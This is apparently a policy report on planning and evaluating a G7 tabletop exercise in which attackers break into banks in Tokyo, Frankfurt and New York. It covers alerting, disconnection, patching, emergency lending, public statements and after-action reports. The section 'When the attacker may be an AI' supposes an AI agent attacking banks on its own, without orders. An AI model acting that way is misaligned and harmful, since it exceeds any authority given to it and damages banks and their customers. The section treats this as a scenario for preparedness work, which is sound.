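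Legal reporting deadlines won't ensure that authorities hear about an attack early. EU rules give a bank four hours to report an incident after classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after noticing it. US rules introduced in 2022 allow up to 36 hours after a bank determines that an incident is serious enough to report, so a New York bank that decides this at noon on Monday could wait until the end of Tuesday. The authorities would depend on banks calling before the deadline, which banks are more likely to do if they don't expect the call to start an investigation. This is one reason the G7 Cyber Expert Group suggests separating an authority's supervisory and coordinating roles.

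The first alert can be short, with just the software's name and version, the signs of an intrusion and any temporary protection. Officials can usually share these details without naming the bank. The bank's identity is more sensitive because supervisors owe confidentiality to the firms they oversee. They generally pass on such information only to authorities with similar duties, often under agreements signed beforehand, which may not cover a finance ministry. The organisers should therefore prepare a technical warning for everyone and a fuller account for those who may lawfully receive it. Omitting the bank's name gives it only limited protection. If only two large Japanese banks use Causeway, anyone who sees a leaked warning has an even chance of guessing which one was attacked.

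The alert also has to reach someone, and at hour 1 it is the middle of the night in Washington and Ottawa. A single contact in each country keeps the process simple, but the Cyber Expert Group acknowledges that this person can become a bottleneck. The Group also recommends fallback channels. Organisers can test both with little effort by announcing at hour 2 that the main contact is on a flight and that the email system can't be trusted.

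### Cutting off an infected bank

By hour 4, banks that deal with the Frankfurt bank have to decide whether to disconnect from it. SIFMA's *Reconnection Framework* (2025) describes repeated incidents in which US financial firms disconnected from outside companies and then struggled to get enough assurance to reconnect.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) gives several reasons to cut a link to an attacked bank. The attacker may still be in the bank's systems, and confidential data sent there could leak. Each new payment also makes it harder to work out later who owes what. The Group gives less weight to the risk of infection spreading through the link, because many firms have invested in controls that greatly reduce it.

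Two banks may have many links, and either bank can disconnect partially, leaving the physical connection in place while blocking the other's access to its systems or stopping traffic in one direction. Refusing messages from the Frankfurt bank protects others from false instructions and causes little disruption, since the bank can't send genuine payments anyway. Holding back payments to it stops the drain on other banks' reserves, as in the earlier example of five banks, but leaves its customers without their money. One compromise is to keep sending wages and other small payments while holding back the large ones between banks, which account for most of the drain.

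Ministers have little direct say in whether firms cut or restore their links to a bank. According to the annex, a bank's cybersecurity team may cut a link in an emergency, but the managers responsible for the business usually decide whether to restore it. A bank can therefore lose its connections within minutes if technicians at dozens of firms separately cut their links to it, and then need days to persuade those firms' managers to restore them.

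Officials can improve the outcome by getting the main banks and the payment system's operator on one call. If only some banks hold back their payments, those that keep paying bear the whole outflow and have a strong reason to stop too. A common rule, such as "small payments continue until 6 p.m.", removes that reason. But it may raise questions under competition law, because rivals would be agreeing on how to treat another bank. The players should find out whether a central bank's invitation is enough to protect the banks.

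### Patching during the payment day

Each of the 40 exposed banks could install the patch at noon, but an untested patch might stop the bank's payments. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Andrew Bailey warned that faster patching could create its own risks if testing and recovery don't keep up.

In this invented example, the patch has a 5% chance of stopping a bank's payments for one day. A bank that waits until night to install it has a 20% chance of a break-in first, which would stop its payments for five days. Across 40 banks, patching at once would cause an average total of two days of lost payments (40 × 0.05 × 1), while break-ins during the wait would cause 40 (40 × 0.2 × 5). Even if installing the patch at night carried no risk, waiting would be better only if the chance of a break-in before then were below 1%.

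But a faulty patch would probably fail in the same way everywhere. The average of two lost days could then mean a 5% chance that all 40 banks stop at once, much as millions of computers did after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. Each bank would be right to patch immediately, but if they all did, they would create a small risk of a disaster. A few smaller banks could patch first. The rest could block outside access to Causeway in the meantime and patch an hour later if nothing breaks. Somebody would have to choose which banks go first, though, and no authority clearly has the power to do this across several countries. The software's maker may be the best choice because it knows which versions its customers run.

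A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. If players announce at hour 7 that the patched banks are safe, the facilitator should ask how they know that no one got in before the patch.

### Lending to a bank that cannot pay

At hour 10, a healthy German bank is €3 billion short because it was expecting payments from the Frankfurt bank, where the intruder is. The Frankfurt bank has been receiving payments all day but cannot send any, so it already has plenty of reserves and a central bank loan would not help it.

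Central banks have long followed a rule, associated with the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, that in a panic they should lend freely to solvent banks, against good collateral and at a high rate. Such a loan would be close to routine for the healthy German bank, because banks in the euro area can borrow overnight at a set rate if they pledge enough suitable assets. At an assumed rate of 4% a year, borrowing €3 billion for one night would cost about €330,000, which a large bank can easily afford. The players should therefore ask whether the bank has enough suitable assets and whether its staff can pledge them within two hours. The payment system could also stay open later, which would help if the missing payments were about to arrive but not if the Frankfurt bank were down for days.

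If the New York bank's trouble leaves German banks short of dollars, the ECB can get dollars from the US Federal Reserve through a standing swap line. The Fed has the same arrangement with the central banks of Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the UK. The ECB normally offers these dollars to banks once a week. The central banks moved to daily offers during the banking stress of March 2023, but even a daily offer could come too late for a payment due that evening.

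Day 4 is much harder. The Frankfurt bank can now send urgent payments by hand, but its lenders want €6 billion back, and some of its records are false, so nobody can say exactly what it owns and owes. Strict proof of solvency could take weeks, but the central bank may only need an upper limit on the damage. Suppose the bank had €12 billion more in assets than in debts before the attack, and investigators can show that the false entries involve no more than €2 billion. The bank would then be solvent even if it lost the full €2 billion. If investigators can't set such a limit, the central bank would be risking public money on a bank that may be insolvent.

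Collateral raises a similar problem. Government bonds held at a separate depository are good security because the attacker has not touched the depository's records. Mortgages are worse because the records of who owes what may be in the systems the attacker changed. If the bank runs out of assets that qualify for ordinary loans, Germany's central bank could lend against other assets at its own risk, though the ECB's Governing Council could object. The two banks could settle much of this in advance by agreeing which assets to pledge and how to transfer them without the bank's main systems.

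The Cyber Expert Group's papers give central banks little help in deciding when to lend. The technical annex has no advice on this and lists liquidity concerns only as one item to resolve before reconnection.

### Speaking before the facts are known

The fake video appears at 6 p.m. in Frankfurt, when the authorities know that intruders are in three banks' systems but not how many other banks are affected. They can say at once that the ECB has not closed any banks, because they know this is true. They can also describe what customers can still do, such as pay by card, and say when the next statement will come. But they should not promise that the attack is over or that no customer has lost money.

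A reference to deposit insurance is accurate but may not address customers' immediate needs. The EU's schemes protect up to €100,000 for each customer at each bank, but they pay out only when a bank fails. A family that can't buy food that evening may instead need to know which cash machines work and whether shops will accept cards from another bank.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group suggests that members of a joint response agree on rules in advance, which might include telling each other before publishing anything and not discussing other members without their consent. Both rules protect trust but can cause delay, especially in this scenario, where the video appears at 2 a.m. in Tokyo. A time limit would help. For instance, a country could have 20 minutes to comment on a draft before the others may publish anything that doesn't concern its banks. The Group also recommends including communications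 experts from the start and preparing for disinformation.

The video is more believable because governments might actually close the banks for a day. The Cyber Expert Group's paper mentions a bank holiday as an example of a step authorities could define in advance. It would give firms time to install patches and would stop customers from withdrawing their money, but it would also frighten people and leave some without cash. If Germany alone closed its banks, foreign firms would still owe and expect payments that German banks could not process. Players may want a bank holiday on Thursday, so those who rule one out on Monday evening should avoid saying "never".

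### When the attacker may be an AI

On day 2, investigators suspect an AI agent because the intruder worked through the night, tried many routes at once and changed its methods within seconds of each failure. A skilled team with good automated tools could leave similar traces. The players may never know for certain, so the facilitator shouldn't confirm whether the attacker was an AI agent.

Most of the earlier decisions don't depend on who or what is behind the attack. A bank that can't send payments needs the same help in either case. But if an AI is acting on its own, a ransom payment or a diplomatic warning may have no effect on it.

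The developer of the commercial model would have to decide quickly whether to suspend the attacker's account. Suspension would slow the attacker, who might continue with another account or an open-weight model. Investigators would also lose a chance to learn which other banks the attacker had entered. The developer might suspend the wrong customer, because a bank's security team reproducing the attack can look much like the attacker. It would be sensible to ask the developer to immediately preserve the logs and warn any other targets it can see, then suspend the account once the banks have protected themselves, or sooner if the attack is spreading.

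The logs could contain private data about the account holder and about other victims. A German supervisor has no general power to demand them from a US company, and a formal request through the courts can take months. US law lets communications companies voluntarily give customers' messages to the authorities in emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. A payments outage probably wouldn't qualify, and it's unclear how far the law applies to AI services. An exercise that included a developer's lawyer could settle much of this in an hour.

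Investigators would probably not know the full extent of the attack by Friday. Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the campaign it disclosed in November 2025, although it closed accounts as it identified them. Finance officials should ask for partial findings, such as a list of targeted banks, instead of waiting for a complete report.

### What the digital ministers' statement offers

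At their June summit, G7 leaders called for information sharing between financial regulators, banks and technology companies, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). 春夏冬, working from a provisional Japanese translation, reports that the chair's statement from the digital and technology ministers' meeting on 20 October calls for G7 members to coordinate how they share information on the risks of frontier models and on incidents that involve them. The statement covers misuse by attackers and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, so an agent that attacks a bank without orders would fall within its scope.

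The ministers also discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including after a model's release, but the statement describes cooperation with developers as voluntary. The detailed Japanese account of the statement mentions no emergency contacts, no deadline for answering a request and no duty to preserve logs or suspend accounts. The statement lists existing schemes, including the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, under which 31 organisations have published reports on how they follow a code of conduct. Those reports could help the organisers prepare, but they would not help an investigator who needs an answer the same night.

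A footnote lists four existing G7 groups: the Cyber Expert Group, which belongs to the finance track, and separate groups for national cybersecurity agencies, digital officials and diplomats. In the scenario, all four might meet on day 2 and ask the same developer for the same logs. The high-level group that the ministers are considering could prevent this, since one of its purposes would be to connect the tracks when a serious AI development moves quickly. If the G7 doesn't create that group, the exercise organisers could have one of the four existing groups contact developers for the others and test whether that works.

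### Access to restricted models

On day 3, the New York bank has a defensive tool that the other two lack. Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and announced four days later that it was closing access to them. According to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), the company said the US government had demanded, on security grounds, that foreigners be denied access. A bank that had built its defences around one of these models would have lost it within a week.

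That week, the G7's leaders discussed the "trusted partners" scheme, which techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI as they hash out* (2026) describes as a way to give other countries access to advanced US models. Access rules can change quickly, so participants in the exercise should use the rules in force on the day and then work out what would happen if they changed during the attack.

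There are good reasons to restrict such models. A model that finds hidden ways into a bank's systems for the bank could also find them for a thief, and each new user adds an account that someone could steal. But banks need a capable enough model to follow UK authorities' advice. In a joint statement that the FCA published in May, the authorities advised firms to consider AI-enabled defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks.

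Not everyone needs access to every model, since Causeway's maker could use one to search the shared program for further flaws and send the repairs to all its customers. Searching each bank's own network for whatever the attacker left behind is harder. The Frankfurt bank could send copies of its systems to New York, but they would contain customers' data and reveal the bank's weaknesses. Temporary access to a model in Frankfurt would be safer for the data, but the US government would have to approve it quickly enough.

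The approval alone may not help much, because the bank would still need a contract, a secure place to run the searches and staff who know how to check the results. A bank that has never used the model would probably get little from it by Friday. Allies who expect to share these tools in a crisis should therefore arrange access beforehand, at least for a few people at each large bank or a national cybersecurity agency. In the exercise, the facilitator can ask the US players to name who would sign the approval, and the German players to name who would use the model an hour later.

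### Reconnecting on Friday

The Frankfurt bank has spent the week rebuilding systems that the attacker controlled. The Bank of England increasingly treats such work as something every bank must be ready for. In its July report on financial stability, it asked firms and authorities to revisit their "current deep cyber recovery capabilities" and their coordination, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026). Three months later, on 15 October, Sarah Breeden said banks could no longer assume their defences would hold. Even before the latest AI models, the Bank's policies accepted that disruption will sometimes happen, as Oakes (2025) explained in *Keynote speech at the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group 2025 conference*. Firms must set a limit on the disruption they could tolerate in each important service and test whether they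 can recover within it.

Recovery isn't complete until other banks are willing to reconnect. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice*, published in 2025, divides the process into phases, each with a result to reach before the next, although some can overlap. The bank first establishes how the attacker got in and what it damaged. It then restores its systems to a state it can show is trustworthy. Next, a person accountable for security or operations signs an attestation explaining what happened, what the bank has repaired and what remains to be done. The Group recommends support from an independent security company. The bank can then exchange test payments with a few partners before reconnecting to everyone.

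A full forensic report usually comes later. According to the technical annex, most firms don't need it to decide, so not having it on day 5 is a weak reason to refuse. A better reason would be that the bank can't explain how the attacker got in, because a rebuilt system with the same vulnerability is no safer than the old one.

The annex recommends making low-value test payments, first in a test system and then in the live one outside business hours. These tests can show that the connection works but are less good at finding subtle damage. If hidden malicious code altered one payment in a thousand at random, 100 test payments would miss it about 90% of the time. The bank would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered payment. If the code altered only payments above €1 million, low-value tests would never find it. The closer monitoring that the Group recommends after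 reconnection therefore matters as much as the tests.

The reconnection papers only partly cover an attack on several banks at once, because they mostly deal with one infected organisation whose clients wait for proof that it is safe. The banks in Tokyo, Frankfurt and New York are also each other's clients, so each might wait for the others to reconnect first. They may also want help from the same few security companies. The annex suggests having arrangements with more than one, but that helps little if all the companies' customers call in the same week. Payment system operators could end the wait by agreeing on an order for reconnecting the banks, perhaps starting with the one whose absence is causing the most trouble.

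Reconnecting over the weekend is probably the better choice for the Frankfurt bank. It can run tests on Saturday and Sunday, while most large payments are paused, and still undo the reconnection if something goes wrong. The G7 Cyber Expert Group notes that good temporary arrangements reduce the pressure to hurry. By Friday, the bank can at least send urgent payments by hand. If that manual process were breaking down, a limited reconnection on Friday evening might be worth the risk. Either way, the central bank should have a loan ready for Monday morning, when customers will be able to move their money freely for the first time in a week.

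## Judging the exercise and acting on the result

After a simulated attack on a bank, officials will probably feel better prepared for a real one, whether or not they are. To find out if the exercise helped, the organisers have to decide beforehand what they will measure, and check months later whether anyone has fixed the faults that participants found.

### What to measure

Four measures suit an exercise about coordination between countries: the time to the first cross-border call, the share of players who had the right contact, the number of decisions players made without legal authority, and the time to an agreed public statement.

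Each measure needs an exact definition. The clock for the first call could start when a player receives the alert and stop when someone abroad who can act on it answers the phone. Leaving a voicemail would not count. This measure is worthless if all seven delegations sit in one room, so the organisers should seat them apart and make them use real telephones. They should also time the call in real minutes, because in an exercise that fits an hour of the story into ten minutes, a call that takes 20 minutes to arrange would otherwise count as two hours.

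To test contacts, the organisers can ask each player to write down, before the exercise starts, whom they would call in another country, and then dial the numbers. Testing legal authority takes more work, because players have to name the law or agreement behind each decision so that lawyers can check it afterwards. Observers should also count the decisions that came too late, because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by deciding nothing. A false statement should count as a failure even if all seven countries approve it quickly.

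Adding many more measures would probably backfire. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review of health exercises, includes a warning from an Irish exercise that testing too many parts of an emergency plan at once can sideline the main response.

Timings and counts can't show whether the players acted sensibly. The G7's 2020 guide suggests that observers also ask whether players judged the problem accurately, followed existing policies, dealt with the problem effectively, and knew what others were doing and why. The answers may conflict, as when a team follows its policy exactly and the problem gets worse. In that case the policy is probably at fault.

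The guide also warns against encouraging participants to "play to pass", and targets can have that effect. The organisers can reduce the temptation by scoring procedures instead of people and by never ranking countries. A country that fears coming last will send its best-rehearsed staff and learn little about the people who would be on duty on an ordinary night.

### An illustration: two exercises, six months apart

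The figures in this example are invented. Forty officials from the seven countries take part in an exercise, then in another six months later with a different scenario but the same measures.

| Measure | Target | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first cross-border call | 60 minutes | 95 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Players who had the right contact | 90% | 26 of 40 (65%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
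| Decisions without legal authority | 0 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Time to an agreed public statement | 120 minutes | 150 minutes | 170 minutes |

The players missed every target in the first exercise, but it was useful because the authorities then corrected their contact lists. The later result suggests that the correction worked. The fall in unauthorised decisions from three to one is weaker evidence, since a small difference in the scenario could have caused it.

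The public statement took 20 minutes longer, possibly because officials now reached more of the right people and each of them wanted to change the draft. An average of the four scores would hide this delay, so the organisers should report each score separately.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

Few researchers have tested whether tabletop exercises help people do better afterwards. In *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) found 140 candidate academic papers on exercises about IT operations and security, and reviewed the 14 that met their criteria. Only three dealt with assessing participants, and just one of those proposed a structured method, in which observers score qualities such as timeliness and accuracy. Evaluations of the exercises themselves relied mainly on discussions, participants' reflections and surveys.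 The review used a single database, which would not have included unpublished government exercises.

Health agencies have studied their exercises for longer, but with similar weaknesses. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Only two studies gave enough information on every item of the reviewers' quality checklist. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covered 29 papers. It found that questionnaires and rating scales were among the most common ways to judge an exercise, and called for more rigorous evaluation.

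Participants usually rate exercises generously. After a pandemic tabletop exercise, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. Such answers measure how confident participants feel that day. An exercise can succeed by revealing that a plan doesn't work, but participants might reasonably feel less prepared afterwards.

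Records of what players did are better evidence. Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education*, studied 23 teams, mostly of students, in cybersecurity tabletop exercises. They gave each team two points for every important task it completed, such as blocking a malicious website, and one for each optional task. Instructors also scored the teams' written messages. When the researchers had AI models score the messages, GPT-5.2 came much closer to the instructors' scores than the older GPT-4o. Automated scoring could help the G7, because feedback by hand can take days or weeks, and people forget in the meantime why they acted as they did. But the model would have to run on a system secure enough to handle the exercise's secrets.

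*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) apparently studied the same teams. It used their emails and activity logs to predict which tasks each team would complete. Given one completed task and one missed task, its best model would identify the completed one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The emails and logs therefore contain information about performance. But both studies measured success inside an exercise, so neither can show that a team would cope better with a real attack.

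The most direct evidence on real emergencies comes from Manchester. On 22 March 2017, 108 health officials and managers there discussed a simulated disaster in a tabletop exercise called Elsa. A week later, hospitals and ambulance services practised responding to a simulated terrorist attack in a real-time exercise called Socrates. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health staff who had responded to that attack or to either of two attacks in London that year. Of the 86 replies, 79 came from people who had responded in Manchester.

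The 36 respondents who had taken part in an exercise felt significantly better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own performance or their organisations' coordination and communication. The exercises may have made little difference, or staff who had missed them may have done better because colleagues who had attended were there to help, as some participants reported.

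Socrates seems to have helped more than Elsa, the tabletop exercise. Of the 28 respondents who attended Socrates, 24 said it had improved their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 who attended Elsa. The groups are very small, and eight people were in both.

The interviews give a more convincing reason to practise. Both exercises had tested a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. Managers used the plan on the night of the bombing because Socrates had given them confidence in it, and ambulance controllers didn't have to phone hospitals to ask for space. If the G7 countries agreed what each could do alone during a fast attack, and practised it, they might avoid similar calls.

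Skryabina and colleagues overstated their evidence when they described it as strong and objective. The evidence depends on what people remembered and chose to report. Three of the five authors had worked in Public Health England's emergency response department at the time of the exercises, though not on the teams that delivered them. The exercises took place only two months before the attack, and one person who had found the practice invaluable did not know whether it would have helped as much after six months.

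*Training Nurses for Disasters* reports a randomised trial of 100 nurses in Taiwan, which offers a little evidence on how long the effects of training last. Nurses who took a two-day disaster course were still better prepared than the others up to 12 weeks later. But the course was more intensive than a day of discussion, and the trial did not test the nurses in a real disaster.

Evidence from insurance is weaker still. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) compares organisations' security practices with their insurance claims. Those that regularly held tabletop exercises and drills were 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber incident. If ten in every 100 organisations without exercises had such an incident, 8.7 in every 100 with them would. Some of the difference may arise because organisations that hold exercises are also more careful in other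 ways. A tabletop exercise mostly prepares people for what happens after a break-in, so it could reduce the number of serious incidents only by helping them contain small ones.

This research supports having the G7 practise a specific plan often and carry out part of the exercise for real, such as the phone calls. It would not justify promising that one day of discussion will make seven governments respond better.

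### How exercises go wrong

High scores may only mean that the scenario was easy. If one obvious order stops the attack with no drawbacks, the players will find it and win. Before the exercise, the organisers can ask a few officials who won't take part to look for such shortcuts, then add a realistic drawback to each. They can also use the Bank of England's published list of factors that make a scenario more severe, which Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) describes.

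Another common failure is that senior people send someone else. A minister's stand-in will often say that the minister would have to decide, which ends the discussion. The organisers should book ministers for one short session well in advance and postpone it if too few can come. A minister may also be unreachable during a real attack, so each country should write down who decides then and test that person too.

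Senior people can also make others cautious. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 exercises with US health departments. They recommended seating people with similar levels of responsibility together and letting the groups share their conclusions later because, as Chambers and colleagues explain, some participants are less comfortable making mistakes in front of certain colleagues.

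In conversation, players can easily assume away technical limits. Recovery times from earlier tests help, but the organisers won't have them for every system, so an observer can list each technical claim that the plan depends on but nobody can prove. After the exercise, supervisors can test the most important claims in a live simulation.

Even good findings may change nothing if nobody has to act on them. Health agencies have repeatedly identified the same lessons from exercises and real disasters, according to earlier research cited by Skryabina and colleagues. The remedy is to give every change a deadline and an owner with the power and budget to make it, then repeat the relevant part of the exercise once the deadline has passed.

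An AI scenario may also be out of date by the day of the exercise, because better models may have appeared since it was written. The organisers should therefore describe the attacker's speed and skills on a separate page and have technical experts update it about two weeks beforehand. They could also replay one decision with half the time to see which procedures would fail next.

Updating the attacker makes results harder to compare from year to year. The G7 guide recommends reviewing priorities as threats change, but warns that unnecessary changes can make improvement hard to track. Keeping the measures the same and recording each attacker's speed would solve most of this problem.

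### Writing the after-action report

An after-action report records what an exercise showed and what must change. It should begin with a timeline drawn from the observers' notes. The organisers can collect the players' first reactions in a short discussion the same day, and hold another a few weeks later, when people have had time to think. Chambers and colleagues found support for holding both discussions.

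The G7 guide recommends linking each weakness to a measurable corrective action, with a responsible party and a target date. The entries below use the invented results from the first exercise.

| What happened | Cause | Change | Owner and deadline | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 40 players lacked the right contact | Nobody updates the list when staff move | Update it every month | Head of each authority's duty desk, one month | Call the numbers at night without warning |
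| Players told a finance ministry the attacked bank's name three times without authority | Agreements on confidential information cover only supervisors | Add named ministry officials to the agreements | Each supervisor's chief lawyer, five months | Send a practice request |
| The public statement took 150 minutes | Every country could rewrite the whole text | Let each country change only the facts about its own banks | Each authority's head of communications, three months | Draft another statement against the clock |

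The cause of a problem is often the hardest part of the report to get right. If the report blamed the missing contacts on careless players, the authorities might send them on a course, and the contact list would be out of date again within months. Each change should be assigned to a post, not just a person, because officials move to other jobs. The G7 has no secretariat, so the leaders of the Cyber Expert Group could keep the joint list of changes and send the finance deputies an update twice a year.

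An entry should stay open until someone has checked that the change works. In the invented example, the statement took even longer in the second exercise, so the heads of communications would have to try something else.

### What the G7 has published about its own lessons

The public can't see any such list from the G7's earlier exercises, not even for the improvements that the Cyber Expert Group tested in May 2026. But the Group has published advice on some of the problems these exercises raise. Its paper on collective incident response covers how to set up, use, maintain and test joint arrangements, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Issues Principles for Collective Cyber Incident Response*. The announcement of the 2026 exercise lists the paper on reconnection among the Group's recent publications but doesn't connect it to any exercise. The exercises may well have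 influenced these papers, but outsiders can't trace a fault from when it appeared to when it was fixed.

### From findings to supervisory guidance

The authorities could act on many findings without new guidance for banks. For example, if a ministry can't reach a central bank at night, the two can fix that themselves. The Japanese official's stated aim was to revise the authorities' own handbooks. Findings about banks or their suppliers take longer to act on, because the Cyber Expert Group can only advise.

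The Group's work on quantum computers, which may one day break the codes that protect bank data, illustrates the usual route. In January, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) published a roadmap, written by a task force from financial authorities and industry, for moving to safer codes. It suggested 2035 as an overall target, with the most critical systems perhaps ready by 2030–32. The roadmap "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", but it suggests that authorities build the subject into their regulatory approaches where appropriate. Approval by ministers doesn't make such papers binding either. Consob's *The G7 has published the document "Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes"* (2020) notes that the ministers and governors approved the exercise guide in 2020 as a set of non-binding guidelines.

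National supervisors then have to decide what to do with the advice. Suppose the exercise shows that no country can quickly list the banks that use a flawed program. EU rules already require financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, so supervisors in France, Germany and Italy might only need to make the registers faster to search. A country without such registers might have to ask its banks to create them. In the United States, several agencies supervise banks, and they normally have to consult the public before making a binding rule.

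Britain has a quicker way to influence firms. In the Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test, participants did not fully understand the Bank's limit on disruption or how their decisions could threaten financial stability, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*. The Bank published the findings and told the firms it regulates to consider them alongside their own tests and real incidents. A bank that ignored the findings could expect questions from its supervisor, even though the instruction was not a new rule.

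The European Commission expects lessons from the Cyber Europe 2026 exercise to strengthen the EU Cyber Blueprint, which sets out who does what in a cyber crisis, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks*.

Supervisors should be slow to make a rule from a single exercise, because the weakness it exposes may come from how the scenario was written. They can first check whether the same weakness appears in real incidents, stress tests or attacks by authorised testers. If it does, the Group could publish common advice and ask each authority to tell the other six countries within a year whether it had adopted the advice and, if not, why. Authorities would remain free to refuse the advice.

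### Objections to the exercises

A tabletop exercise doesn't test banks' live defences, where British testers have found basic gaps, so ministers should never cite a successful exercise as evidence that banks are safe. Authorities need both tabletop exercises and live tests, because a test of one bank's defences can't show whether a supervisor may legally share that bank's name with another country.

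Secrecy is a more serious problem, because governments could hide a poor result and nobody would press them to improve. They have to protect some details, such as unrepaired flaws and the names of weak banks, but other public bodies have published accounts of their exercises. CISA's *Cyber Storm 2020 After-Action Report* (2020) has a chapter on findings and is marked as free for anyone to share, and the organisers of Cyber Europe 2022 also released an after-action report. The G7 could at least publish how many changes it had agreed on, which subjects they covered and how many were overdue. National auditors or parliamentary committees with security clearance could check the rest.

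Others would rather spend the money on patching than on exercises, and for a single bank with a small budget they may be right. CIR Magazine's *Tabletop drills cut cyber event likelihood by 13%* reports that Marsh's analysis ranked incident response planning fourth among security measures, behind tools that detect intruders on individual computers, monitoring of activity records, and staff training.

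The G7's choice is different because an exercise for authorities mainly uses officials' time. At an assumed €100 an hour, the 1,840 hours in the earlier example would cost €184,000. Even if preparation quadrupled the total, €736,000 would pay for very little patching across the banks of seven countries. The objection is stronger if the G7 keeps holding exercises and changes nothing afterwards.

A G7 exercise also leaves out most of the world's banks, although G7 countries are home to 21 of the 29 on the Financial Stability Board's 2025 list of globally important banks. An attack could still reach these banks from outside the G7, so the organisers could add a fifth measure, the time it takes to warn a central bank in a non-member country.
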